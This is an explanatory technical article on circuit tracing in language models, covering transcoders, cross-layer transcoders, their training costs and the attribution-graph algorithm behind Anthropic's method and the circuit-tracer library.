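# Circuit tracing on open-weight language models with transcoders and Neuronpedia

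## What is circuit tracing, and what are transcoders?

Circuit tracing is a method for working out the internal steps a language model takes to get from a prompt to its next word. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Activity standing for Dallas raised activity standing for Texas, which combined with activity for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity standing for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

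Circuit tracing is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer what neural networks compute. It produces an attribution graph, whose nodes are pieces of the prompt, items of internal activity and candidate next words. Arrows show how much each node contributes to later ones. Because the model's own parts are hard to read, researchers first train a more readable substitute, called a transcoder, to do the work of one kind of component. They then trace the model with the substitute in place. Since May 2025, anyone has been able to use the method on open-weight models, whose trained parameters are free to download, through the software library circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting the internals of language models.

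### Inside a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer of the model then computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It does no processing of its own, and information passes between layers only through it.

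A layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between token positions. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, the attention pattern, and copies information across in proportion to those weights. In the Dallas prompt, attention has to bring whatever the model has worked out at "Dallas" forward to the last token, where the answer appears. The second part is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one token position at a time. It contains neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has entries. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector and passes it through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves the rest alone. In symbols, one layer does this to the vector x at a token:

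x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities.

Tracing is possible because the residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can split what a later layer reads from it into contributions from each earlier component. Elhage and colleagues showed that multiplying one layer's output weights by another's input weights gives "virtual weights" that connect the two directly, however many layers lie between them. An MLP's output can't be split this way, because it is a nonlinear function of the sum. In that work, they mostly studied models without MLPs, and they wrote that they had had much less success understanding MLP layers.

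### Superposition and sparse features

The obvious way to study an MLP is to find out what each neuron responds to, but a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and for years most researchers considered them the norm, though some have since gone back to studying individual neurons.

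The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern over many neurons, and the patterns overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in tiny networks that had to store five artificial signals in two dimensions. The networks stored only the two most important signals, at right angles to each other, when the signals were active most of the time, but stored more than two, with overlap, when each signal was rarely active.

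Signals can overlap with little interference only if they are sparse, so that two are rarely active together. Suppose five signals are assigned to five evenly spaced directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart. If one signal is active at strength 1, it also produces a reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU leaves only the active signal, somewhat weakened. But if two signals that are not neighbours are active together, they largely cancel each other, and only the unused direction between them gives a positive output.

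Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons mix meanings. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which so few neurons could be active at once that superposition was impossible, and the neurons still mixed meanings. A neuron that responds ambiguously to two situations can improve a model's predictions more than one that responds cleanly to a single situation. They concluded that it was better to leave the model's training unchanged and look for the sparse patterns in the trained model.

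### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

The tool that Bricken and colleagues used for this was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, developed at about the same time. An SAE is a small separate network with one very wide hidden layer. Each unit of that layer is a feature, and feature i has two vectors of its own. The encoder vector eᵢ determines how strongly the feature responds to an input x, and the decoder vector dᵢ is what the feature adds to the output:

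zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

output = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Here zᵢ is the feature's activation and the b terms are constants learned in training. Training pushes the output to be a copy of x, while a penalty on the total activation keeps most features at zero:

SAE loss = ‖x − output‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse copy. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the features should stand for. They label each feature afterwards, mostly by looking at the texts on which it is most active. In their main example, Bricken and colleagues split the activity of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, many of which had a recognisable meaning.

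An SAE describes a state. It gives an inventory of what the model represents at one point, and it contains no information about how an MLP gets from its input to its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, kept the architecture and changed the target. Their transcoder receives the input of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output:

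transcoder loss = ‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

A transcoder can therefore take the MLP's place in the running model, which an SAE cannot do.

Suppose a researcher has one SAE before an MLP and another after it, and wants to know whether an early feature for Polish surnames drives some later feature. Thousands of neurons lie between the two features, each with its own nonlinearity. The effect of increasing the first feature on the second depends on which neurons are active, and therefore on everything else in the text. The researcher can measure the effect on one prompt, but on another, English surnames may drive the later feature just as well, or the Polish surname feature may be active and have no effect.

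With transcoders in both places this difficulty goes away. An early feature i with activation zᵢ adds zᵢdᵢ to the residual stream. The stream carries that addition upwards unchanged, and a feature j in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector. So the direct contribution of i to j is

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The first factor varies from prompt to prompt, while the second is a single number that is fixed after training and works like a weight between two neurons. If this weight is 0.5, the earlier feature adds 2 to the later feature's input when its activation is 4, and 0.5 when its activation is 1. A researcher can find the largest contributors to a feature, then the largest contributors to each of those, and so on back to the prompt. The resulting set of connected features is a circuit.

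The weight alone doesn't fully describe how one feature affects another. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the technique to an image generator, points out that the product is fixed only along paths through MLPs. When an attention head carries a feature's effect to another token, the attention pattern, which changes with the prompt, scales that effect. Circuit tracing therefore holds the patterns fixed at their values on the prompt being studied. Two features can also have a large weight between them but never be active on the same text, in which case the weight has no effect on the model's behavior.

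Dunefsky and colleagues picked a random feature from a transcoder for GPT2-small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, and tried to work out what it meant without reading any text on which it was active. They used only the transcoder's fixed weights and the strengths of other features' contributions on a few prompts whose text was hidden from them. The contributing features had high weights for semicolons, opening brackets, surnames, and years such as 1973, so they guessed that the feature marked semicolons inside citations. They then read the hidden text and found "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", which matched their guess.

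Changing the target does not seem to make transcoders less readable or less accurate than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from the same layer of Pythia-410M, an open research model, without knowing which were which. They saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference too small to mean much. They also inserted both kinds of network into three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and measured how much worse the models' predictions became. The transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better at equal sparsity, though the researchers had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders.

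In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found a clearer advantage for transcoders in readability. They had a language model describe each feature, then used a second pass to identify from the description which texts activate the feature. On the small model Pythia-160M, with 32 features active per token, the second pass was correct 79% of the time for transcoders and 70% for SAEs. However, the plain transcoders were slightly less accurate than the SAEs, raising the model's prediction loss by 1.23% compared with 1.10%. Only a modified transcoder with an extra linear path from input to output did better than the SAEs, raising the loss by 0.73%.

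### From GPT-2 to public tools

Two earlier groups had suggested transcoders, one under the name "MLP stretchers", but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to explore them in detail. Their circuits came from a handful of case studies on small models. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers that took the approach much further. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method and applied it mainly to an 18-layer research model. The companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

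Both papers replaced all of the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can add to the outputs of several layers at once, and called the result a replacement model. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the word "rabbit" were already active before Haiku began the second line of a rhyming couplet, and the line ended in "rabbit". They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

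Outsiders could browse the graphs that Anthropic published but could not make their own graphs of Haiku, because users of a closed model see only the text it returns. Researchers must record the inputs and outputs of a model's MLPs over a huge amount of text to train a transcoder. They also need the model's weights to compute the contributions, and they have to change a feature's activity while the model is running to test a graph. All of this requires a copy of the model, so outsiders can trace circuits only in open-weight models.

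Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the public version on 29 May. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, wrote the circuit-tracer library, and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, added the method to that site. The first demonstrations used Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b, which have roughly two billion and one billion parameters. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *circuit-tracer* that no public implementation of Anthropic's algorithm existed when work on the library began.

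### The model and its stand-in

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it may not show how the original model works. A transcoder is trained to match the MLP's output, and there may be many ways to produce the same output. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might have learned a different function, one whose output differs from the MLP's on unfamiliar input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, raises the same concern about shortcuts and memorised answers. For instance, the replacement model could have a feature that leads straight from Dallas to Austin, while the original model gets there through an intermediate step, Texas.

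Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the replacement model follows the same steps as the original model. They treat a graph as a hypothesis about the original model that still needs testing. The California swap was such a test. Lindsey and colleagues found the Texas features in the replacement model, then made the swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, which answered "Sacramento".

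## How does a cross-layer transcoder work, and what does it cost to train one?

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP, so replacing all of a model's MLPs requires a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs), one trained for each layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a single network that imitates all the MLPs together. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later layer.

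### Why features write to later layers

Several layers of a model often strengthen the same signal in turn. PLTs need a new feature for each step, because a PLT feature can write only to its own layer. In a CLT, one feature can account for the whole series. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the right answer is Denmark. The PLT graph contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, features in layer 1 replaced the whole path.

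Shorter paths leave a researcher with fewer steps to interpret. On one analogy prompt about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer was 2.3 steps long with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs, each with 10 million features. A path is also less likely to break off with a CLT. If the PLTs lack a feature for one step, a researcher can't trace the path back any further. But a CLT can skip steps that the original model takes.

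Most features write to later layers. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they added up the squared lengths of its decoder vectors and calculated the share that belonged to later layers. The share was generally above 0.8, but the late layers also contained a distinct group of features with a share of about 0.5. Each feature in this group responds to nearly the same input as a single neuron in the original MLP.

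It is less clear what these connections correspond to in the original model. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen, Nanda et al., 2025) lists this as an open question. The joint report collects results from researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, who trained their own transcoders in the months after Anthropic's papers.

### The training objective

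As with any transcoder, training adjusts a CLT so that it predicts the MLPs' recorded outputs from their inputs with few features active.

A feature i has one encoder vector eᵢ. It also has a separate decoder vector dᵢ(m) for each layer m that it can write to. Its activation depends only on the residual stream x at its own layer:

zᵢ = JumpReLU(eᵢ · x)

The CLT's prediction for the MLP in layer m adds up the contributions of features in that layer and all earlier ones:

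output(m) = sum of zᵢ dᵢ(m) over all features i in layers 1 to m

A feature has the same activation zᵢ at every layer it writes to, but its decoder vectors can differ between layers. For example, a Copenhagen feature could add one vector to the output of layer 1 and a different one to the output of layer 9. For a PLT, the sum would include only the features of layer m.

Ameisen and colleagues trained their CLTs to minimise the sum of two terms:

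reconstruction loss = sum over all layers m of ‖MLP(m) − output(m)‖²

sparsity penalty = λ × sum over all features i of tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × zᵢ)

Here MLP(m) is the true output of the MLP in layer m, and the first term measures how far the predictions are from it. All layers share this loss, so training has to fit them jointly.

The second term keeps most features inactive. The function tanh rises almost in proportion to its input at first and then levels off at 1, and the constant c sets how soon it levels off. A strongly active feature is therefore penalized only slightly more than a moderately active one, so the penalty approximates a count of the active features. The first sparse autoencoders used a simpler penalty on total activation, which also weakens features that should be strongly active.

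The factor ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all the feature's decoder vectors. Without it, training could lower the penalty while leaving the output unchanged, by halving a feature's activation and doubling its decoder vectors.

The largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The Claude 3.5 Haiku CLT had an average of 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7%. Errors matter more when the CLT replaces all the MLPs in a running model, because each layer then receives input that the errors of earlier layers have already distorted. When the CLT replaced the MLPs of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence,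 so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

### JumpReLU, TopK and dead features

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 2, an input of 1.5 gives 0 and an input of 3 gives 3. Plain ReLU can also set the 1.5 to 0 if the model learns a bias of -2, but that bias also reduces the 3 to 1. JumpReLU's threshold therefore controls whether a feature is active without changing how strongly it activates.

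Each feature learns its own threshold. A tiny change in the threshold usually has no effect on the output, so the ordinary gradient can't be used to learn where the threshold should be. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google's transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, instead uses an approximate gradient for activations near the threshold.

TopK is simpler than JumpReLU because it keeps the K largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The researcher therefore chooses the number of active features directly and needs no sparsity penalty. With JumpReLU, the researcher can only set the strength of the penalty and see during training what average number of active features per token (L0) it produces, so reaching a particular L0 can take several runs.

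Both methods can produce dead features, which never activate on any text but still take up memory. They rarely recover without help, because training mostly adjusts features on tokens where they are active. One remedy is an extra penalty that raises the input of inactive features towards their thresholds. Another is an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to predict the error that live features leave. The joint report warns that the first remedy can give a false impression of improvement, since it may keep useless features active.

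On GPT-2, the five groups got their best CLTs with JumpReLU, but only after careful tuning, because the penalty strength, the constant c and the learning rate affect one another. They considered TopK a solid alternative, and on Llama 3.2 1B it performed about as well as JumpReLU. They also found that they got better sparse graphs by training with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then removing the least important ones from the graph, than by training the sparsest possible transcoder.

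### How the designs compare

Low reconstruction error does not guarantee a useful graph, so researchers also compare transcoders by replacement score. This is the share of the influence on the model's output that traces back to the prompt entirely through features, with no reconstruction errors along the path.

Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did better than PLTs with the same number of features on every metric they used. On one example prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 for a CLT and 0.37 for PLTs. The completeness score, which is more lenient because it gives partial credit, was nearly the same for both, at 0.80 and 0.78. Comparing equal numbers of features favours the CLT, however, because each of its features has many more parameters. Among transcoders that cost the same to train, CLTs were better on some metrics and about as good on others. They needed far fewer features to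 reach a given level of performance, which made up for the higher cost of each feature.

The joint report found that CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than PLTs on GPT-2, even with the same number of parameters, and that they also did better on Llama 3.2 1B. But the five groups noted that PLTs were not dramatically worse, so a researcher who can't train a CLT can still get useful graphs from PLTs.

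The advantage may also depend on the model and the measure. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applies both designs to an image model, ViT-B/32. Replacing the model's MLPs with either design had very similar effects on its classifications. Both worked well in the last few layers but poorly when they replaced every layer for every image patch.

Several groups have looked for a cheaper design that keeps the benefits of a CLT. One is the skip transcoder, the modified design from Paulo and colleagues with an extra linear path:

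output = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b + Wx

The matrix W can learn the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, which leaves the features to model the rest. The skip path also carries the effects of earlier features forward through each layer, so in principle it could partly replace cross-layer decoders. Paulo and colleagues expected the lower error of skip transcoders to help with circuits, but they did not test this.

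The five groups found that the lower reconstruction error of skip transcoders brought no clear improvement in replacement score on GPT-2. They suspect that the direct path passes on errors from earlier layers along with useful signals. The reconstruction loss counts everything the path transmits, while the replacement score counts only what comes from features. On Llama, skip transcoders seemed to have some advantage, though a smaller one than cross-layer transcoders did.

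McDougall and colleagues got a more favourable result with Gemma 3 1B. Direct paths lowered the reconstruction error of both PLTs and CLTs, and graphs needed fewer features to account for a given share of the influence. But they showed the second result on only one prompt and did not report replacement scores for that prompt. The two findings are therefore compatible, because a skip transcoder might concentrate influence in fewer features while errors still account for much of it.

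A second alternative, the incremental CLT, gives each feature an encoder and a decoder in every layer from its first onwards. The feature's activation at each layer is the running total of what its encoders have detected. Features that write to the same layer share decoder weights, which cuts computation to that of PLTs with the same number of features. This design did about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters, and with a direct path added it matched CLTs of equal size, a result that the five groups were still investigating. They also tried giving each feature the same decoder vector at every layer, with adjustable scaling, but this did no better than the incremental version.

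Changing the training goal did not help either. The five groups took a skip transcoder for GPT-2 and trained it further to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's. This reduced the mismatch from 0.33 to 0.20 but also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) tried optimising the replacement score directly and found training unstable and noisy. For now, researchers train on reconstruction error and hope that reducing it leads to better graphs.

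### One budget for all layers

TopK normally gives each layer of a CLT the same number of active features, although some layers are much harder to imitate than others. The five groups had briefly tried choosing the top features from all layers together, with promising early results. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) tested this idea systematically in *Cross-Layer TopK*, using Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 36 layers and about eight billion parameters.

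Their method allows each token 360 active features, an average of ten per layer. It scores every feature in the model by multiplying its activation by the length of its decoder vectors, then keeps the 360 highest-scoring features regardless of layer. They compared it with three other CLTs, each with 32,768 features per layer and trained on 3.2 billion tokens. The first used equal-budget TopK, which keeps ten active features in every layer. The second used BatchTopK, which spreads a single budget over all the layers and all the tokens in a training batch. The third used JumpReLU.

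The table gives the unexplained variance, which is the squared reconstruction error as a share of the variation in the MLP outputs. The graph scores are averages over the same 100 prompts.

| CLT | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Dead features | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Equal-budget TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
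| BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | not reported | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK had the lowest error and the best graphs. Equal-budget TopK achieved most of the same reduction in error relative to JumpReLU, and sharing the budget lowered the error by only another 0.57 percentage points. The better replacement score, however, depends on sharing, since equal-budget TopK scored slightly below JumpReLU.

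The comparison with JumpReLU is hard to interpret. Two-fifths of the JumpReLU version's features were dead, which left it with far fewer usable ones, and Zhuo and colleagues report that it was sensitive to the strength of the penalty. They also used a penalty that steers L0 towards a target, unlike the tanh penalty in Anthropic's recipe. The five groups got their best GPT-2 results from a well-tuned JumpReLU, so the gap may be due as much to tuning as to the method.

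The comparison with equal-budget TopK is cleaner because only the selection method differs. Under equal budgets, unexplained variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers and more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. Cross-Layer TopK moved features to the middle layers, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16, and left the last layer with fewer than one on average. The last layers can work with so few because features from earlier layers also write to them. Even so, error rose by up to 2.2 points in the final nine layers, while it fell in 27 layers.

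BatchTopK looked slightly better than Cross-Layer TopK during training, with an error of 26.98%. But someone who traces a single prompt has no batch to choose from, so the researchers had to estimate a fixed threshold for each feature after training. The estimates were too high, especially for rare features, and the error rose to 29.04%.

Zhuo and colleagues also found that unexplained variance scales as the number of features per layer to the power −0.16, and as the number of active features to the power −0.13. Doubling the number of features per layer therefore lowers unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowers it by about 9%. Halving it by increasing features per layer alone would take about 76 times as many, if the trend continued well beyond the tested range of 8,192 to 32,768.

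### What training costs

Most of a CLT's parameters are in its decoders. In a model with L layers, a feature in the first layer needs L decoder vectors and a feature in the last needs one, so the average is (L + 1)/2. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so a CLT for it averages 13.5 decoder vectors per feature, compared with one in a PLT. With a fixed number of features in each layer, the total size of the decoders grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

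Draye and colleagues give the example of a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B with 98,304 features in each of 16 layers. It would have about 27.4 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as Llama-3.2-1B itself. PLTs with the same number of features would have about 6.4 billion.

Training a CLT takes several times more memory than storing it. Adam, the usual optimisation algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter, and the five groups generally had to store these at 32-bit precision to keep training stable. At two bytes for each parameter and eight for its averages, the Llama example would need about 274 gigabytes, more than three of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 processors can hold. A researcher can train PLTs one layer at a time to save memory, but all the layers of a CLT have to be in memory together.

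Ameisen and colleagues estimated how long it would take to train CLTs for two open-weight models. For Gemma 2 2B, a CLT with 2 million features and 1 billion training tokens would take roughly 210 hours on one H100, or about 26 hours on eight. For Gemma 2 9B, a CLT with 5 million features and 3 billion training tokens would take 3,844 hours on one H100, or 20 days on eight. Both estimates assume the GPUs run at half their theoretical speed.

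Actual runs can be less efficient than Anthropic's estimates suggest. CLT-Forge, the open-source library that Draye and colleagues released in March 2026, took 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100s, or about 141 processor hours, to train a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B. The CLT had about 1 million features, was trained on 307 million tokens, and explained about 75% of the variance in the MLP outputs. By the arithmetic behind Anthropic's estimates, a run of that size should take about 20 processor hours. Many university groups could still manage a run of 141 processor hours. A CLT for GPT-2 took just over five hours on the same hardware.

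Much of the potential saving comes from having few features active at once. A standard implementation multiplies every activation, including the zeros, by its decoder vectors. Sparse kernels, routines written for data that is mostly zeros, look up only the vectors of active features and add them together. McDougall and colleagues report that with these kernels, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. The kernels don't reduce the number of parameters, so the team still had to split the decoders over many processors.

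Sparse kernels outperform the standard method only when few enough features are active, so CLT-Forge starts with the standard method and switches to sparse kernels during training. In its tests, the two performed equally at about 100 active features when a layer had 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. Speed also depends on the sparse implementation, and in one benchmark by the five groups, the slowest took 8.35 seconds and the fastest 0.84.

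Cross-Layer TopK suits this approach because every token has the same number of active features, which fixes the amount of data in advance. On 128 processors, Zhuo and colleagues cut the time for one training step from 1.025 seconds to 0.355, a 2.9-fold speed-up. Training became 1.9 times as fast just from dividing the decoders differently between processors, so that they exchanged only the active features instead of complete outputs. At the final speed, the 3.2 billion training tokens would take about 39 hours on those processors, compared with about 111 before.

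Storage can be as much of an obstacle as computing time. Saving the inputs and outputs of all of Llama 3.2 1B's MLPs for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes. CLT-Forge compresses this data, which reduced the storage for its Llama run from about 20 terabytes to about 4, though the lower precision introduces an error of 12.5%. Researchers can also compute the data during training and keep only a small buffer, but this makes it harder to shuffle tokens from different texts. Ameisen and colleagues found that results were significantly worse without shuffling, while the five groups found that training without it was less stable but had little effect on the final CLT.

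Another way to save time is to begin with PLTs, which are quicker to train. McDougall and colleagues initialized each CLT with features from trained PLTs. They selected features layer by layer, starting from the first, and after each pick ruled out the most similar features in later layers so that the CLT would not begin with several copies of the same concept. They then gradually reduced the number of active features over 50,000 training steps. Even with these shortcuts, they trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the three larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, they trained PLTs.

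## How is an attribution graph computed from a prompt?

Once a transcoder exists, tracing a prompt needs no further training. The algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues, which the circuit-tracer library also uses, first runs the prompt through the original model and records its internal activations. From these it builds a simplified version of the model that is exact for that prompt and in which contributions add up. It then works backwards from the likely next words to find how much each token, feature and error contributes to later parts of the computation. The resulting graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the last step removes most of them.

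### Recording features and adding back errors

While the model processes the prompt, the software saves the input and output of every MLP at every token, along with the attention patterns. It passes each saved input through the transcoder's encoder to find which features are active and how strongly. The graph has one node for each active feature at each token, so a feature that is active on two tokens becomes two nodes. With about a hundred active features per token, a ten-token prompt has about a thousand feature nodes.

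The features read the original model's saved inputs, so mistakes can't build up from layer to layer, as they do when a transcoder replaces the MLPs in a running model. But the transcoder's prediction for each MLP is still somewhat wrong. The algorithm therefore computes the difference at every layer m and every token, and adds it back as a constant:

error(m) = MLP(m) − output(m)

Suppose one entry of an MLP's true output is 5.0 and the active features account for 4.4 of it. The error is the remaining 0.6, and adding it back gives 5.0.

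Each of these differences is an error node in the graph. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so a ten-token prompt adds 260 error nodes. An error node has edges to later nodes, because later layers read the MLP's whole output, including the part the features missed. It has no incoming edges, because the transcoder contains no information about how the MLP produced that part. A researcher who follows a path back to an error node can't trace it any further, and the five groups' joint report found that error nodes often block the important paths.

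### Freezing attention and normalisation

Two operations still prevent contributions from simply adding together. One is computing attention patterns, because a feature can affect both which tokens a head copies from and what it copies. The other is normalisation, which divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its overall size before it enters an attention head or an MLP. A feature that makes the vector larger therefore shrinks the contributions of all the others.

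The algorithm fixes the attention patterns and the divisors at their values from the original run. A head with a fixed pattern only multiplies vectors by constants and adds them together, and dividing by a fixed number only rescales them. The drawback is that the graph includes the information that heads move between tokens but not why they move it.

Ameisen and colleagues call the result the local replacement model. By construction, it exactly reproduces all of the original model's activations and logits for the prompt it was built from. A worse transcoder would have larger errors, but the output would still match, so exact agreement is not evidence that the transcoder follows the same steps as the model.

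The agreement also holds only at one point. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at a chosen point but can differ from it elsewhere. In the example above, if a researcher weakens the features so that they supply 3.0 instead of 4.4, the local replacement model gives 3.6, because the error stays at 0.6, but the original MLP might give something quite different.

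The only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation function, whose input is a sum of contributions from the tokens, earlier features and errors.

### The edge formula

An edge measures how much a source adds to the input of a target on this prompt. For a source feature s and a target feature t in a later layer, it is

edge(s → t) = z_s × sum over layers m of [d_s(m) · J(m) e_t]

where the sum runs from the layer of s to the last layer before t. The formula has four parts:

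- z_s is the activation of the source feature on this prompt.
- d_s(m) is the source's decoder vector for layer m.
- e_t is the target's encoder vector.
- J(m) is a matrix, called a Jacobian, that describes what happens to the signal between the point where s writes and the point where t reads. The signal can stay at its own token in the residual stream, or attention heads can carry it to later tokens. J(m) adds up all of these routes.

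The residual stream passes a vector on unchanged. If it is the only route, and setting aside the constant scaling from normalisation, each term is just the dot product of a decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. Take a feature in layer 1 with an activation of 4 and a target in layer 3 at the same token. The source's decoder vector for layer 1 has a dot product of 0.2 with the target's encoder vector, and its decoder vector for layer 2 has a dot product of 0.3. The edge is

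4 × (0.2 + 0.3) = 2.0

The source also has a decoder vector for layer 3, but this vector doesn't affect the target, because the target reads the residual stream before the layer-3 MLP adds its output.

A route through an attention head also depends on the attention weight and the head's fixed matrix. Suppose the target is at a later token, and a single head in layer 2 connects the two positions with an attention weight of 0.5. If the layer-1 decoder vector, after passing through the head's matrix, has a dot product of 0.6 with the encoder vector, the edge is 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2, where 4 is the source feature's activation. On another prompt, the attention weight might be 0.1, and the same two features at the same activation would have an edge of 0.24.

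One of Anthropic's examples depends on such routes. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". Features at "Digital" have edges to features at the end of the prompt that favour continuing with a D. The two groups are at different tokens, so attention heads must carry all of that contribution. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where the heads attend, which the graph doesn't show because the attention patterns are frozen.

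With per-layer transcoders, the sum has only one term, because each feature writes to a single layer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this version for a Gemma 3 model that handles images as well as text.

Other kinds of edges use the same calculation with different vectors. If the source is a token, its embedding (the vector with which the token enters the model) replaces the activation and decoder vector. If the source is an error node, the error replaces them. If the target is a possible next word, the weights that turn the final vector into that word's logit replace the encoder vector.

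The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, apart from a constant if the transcoder has bias terms. If the layer-3 target has a total input of 5.0, the layer-1 feature supplies 40% of it. However, an edge does not measure how much the target's activation would change if the source were absent. Suppose the target uses JumpReLU with a threshold of 4. Without the source, its input would fall from 5.0 to 3.0, which is below the threshold, so its activation would drop from 5.0 to zero, even though the edge is only 2.0.

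### One backward pass for each target

The algorithm finds all the edges into a feature with one backward pass, because computing J(m) separately for every pair of nodes would be slow. A backward pass, which is also used in training, computes gradients for the whole model. A gradient describes how much a number late in a computation changes when earlier numbers change slightly. The algorithm starts the pass at the feature's input, which gives J(m) e_t for every layer and every earlier token at once. It then takes the dot product of J(m) e_t with each source's decoder vectors and multiplies the result by the source's activation.

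During this pass, the algorithm blocks the gradient at the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors and the MLP outputs. Blocking it at the MLP outputs keeps direct effects separate from indirect ones. If a Dallas feature raises the "Austin" logit through a Texas feature, that effect should appear as two edges, Dallas to Texas and Texas to "Austin". Without the block, it would also be counted in a direct edge from Dallas to "Austin".

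Gradients are exact here because everything between source and target is linear. Usually, they only approximate the effect of a larger change. According to Hanna and colleagues, some earlier methods for finding feature circuits set active features to zero one at a time and reran the model for each. Others used gradients of the unmodified model, which was faster but less accurate.

The algorithm starts from output nodes. By default, circuit-tracer creates one for each of the most likely next tokens, stopping when they cover 95% of the probability or when there are ten. If the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 6%, the graph has two output nodes. A researcher can also trace the difference between two logits, for example to find out why the model gives one word a higher probability than another.

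*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether Qwen-3 models plan ahead, traces couplets back from the logit of the rhyming word. It also points out that the target could instead be a direction in the model's activations that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request. Researchers would have to find the right direction first, and few have tried this approach.

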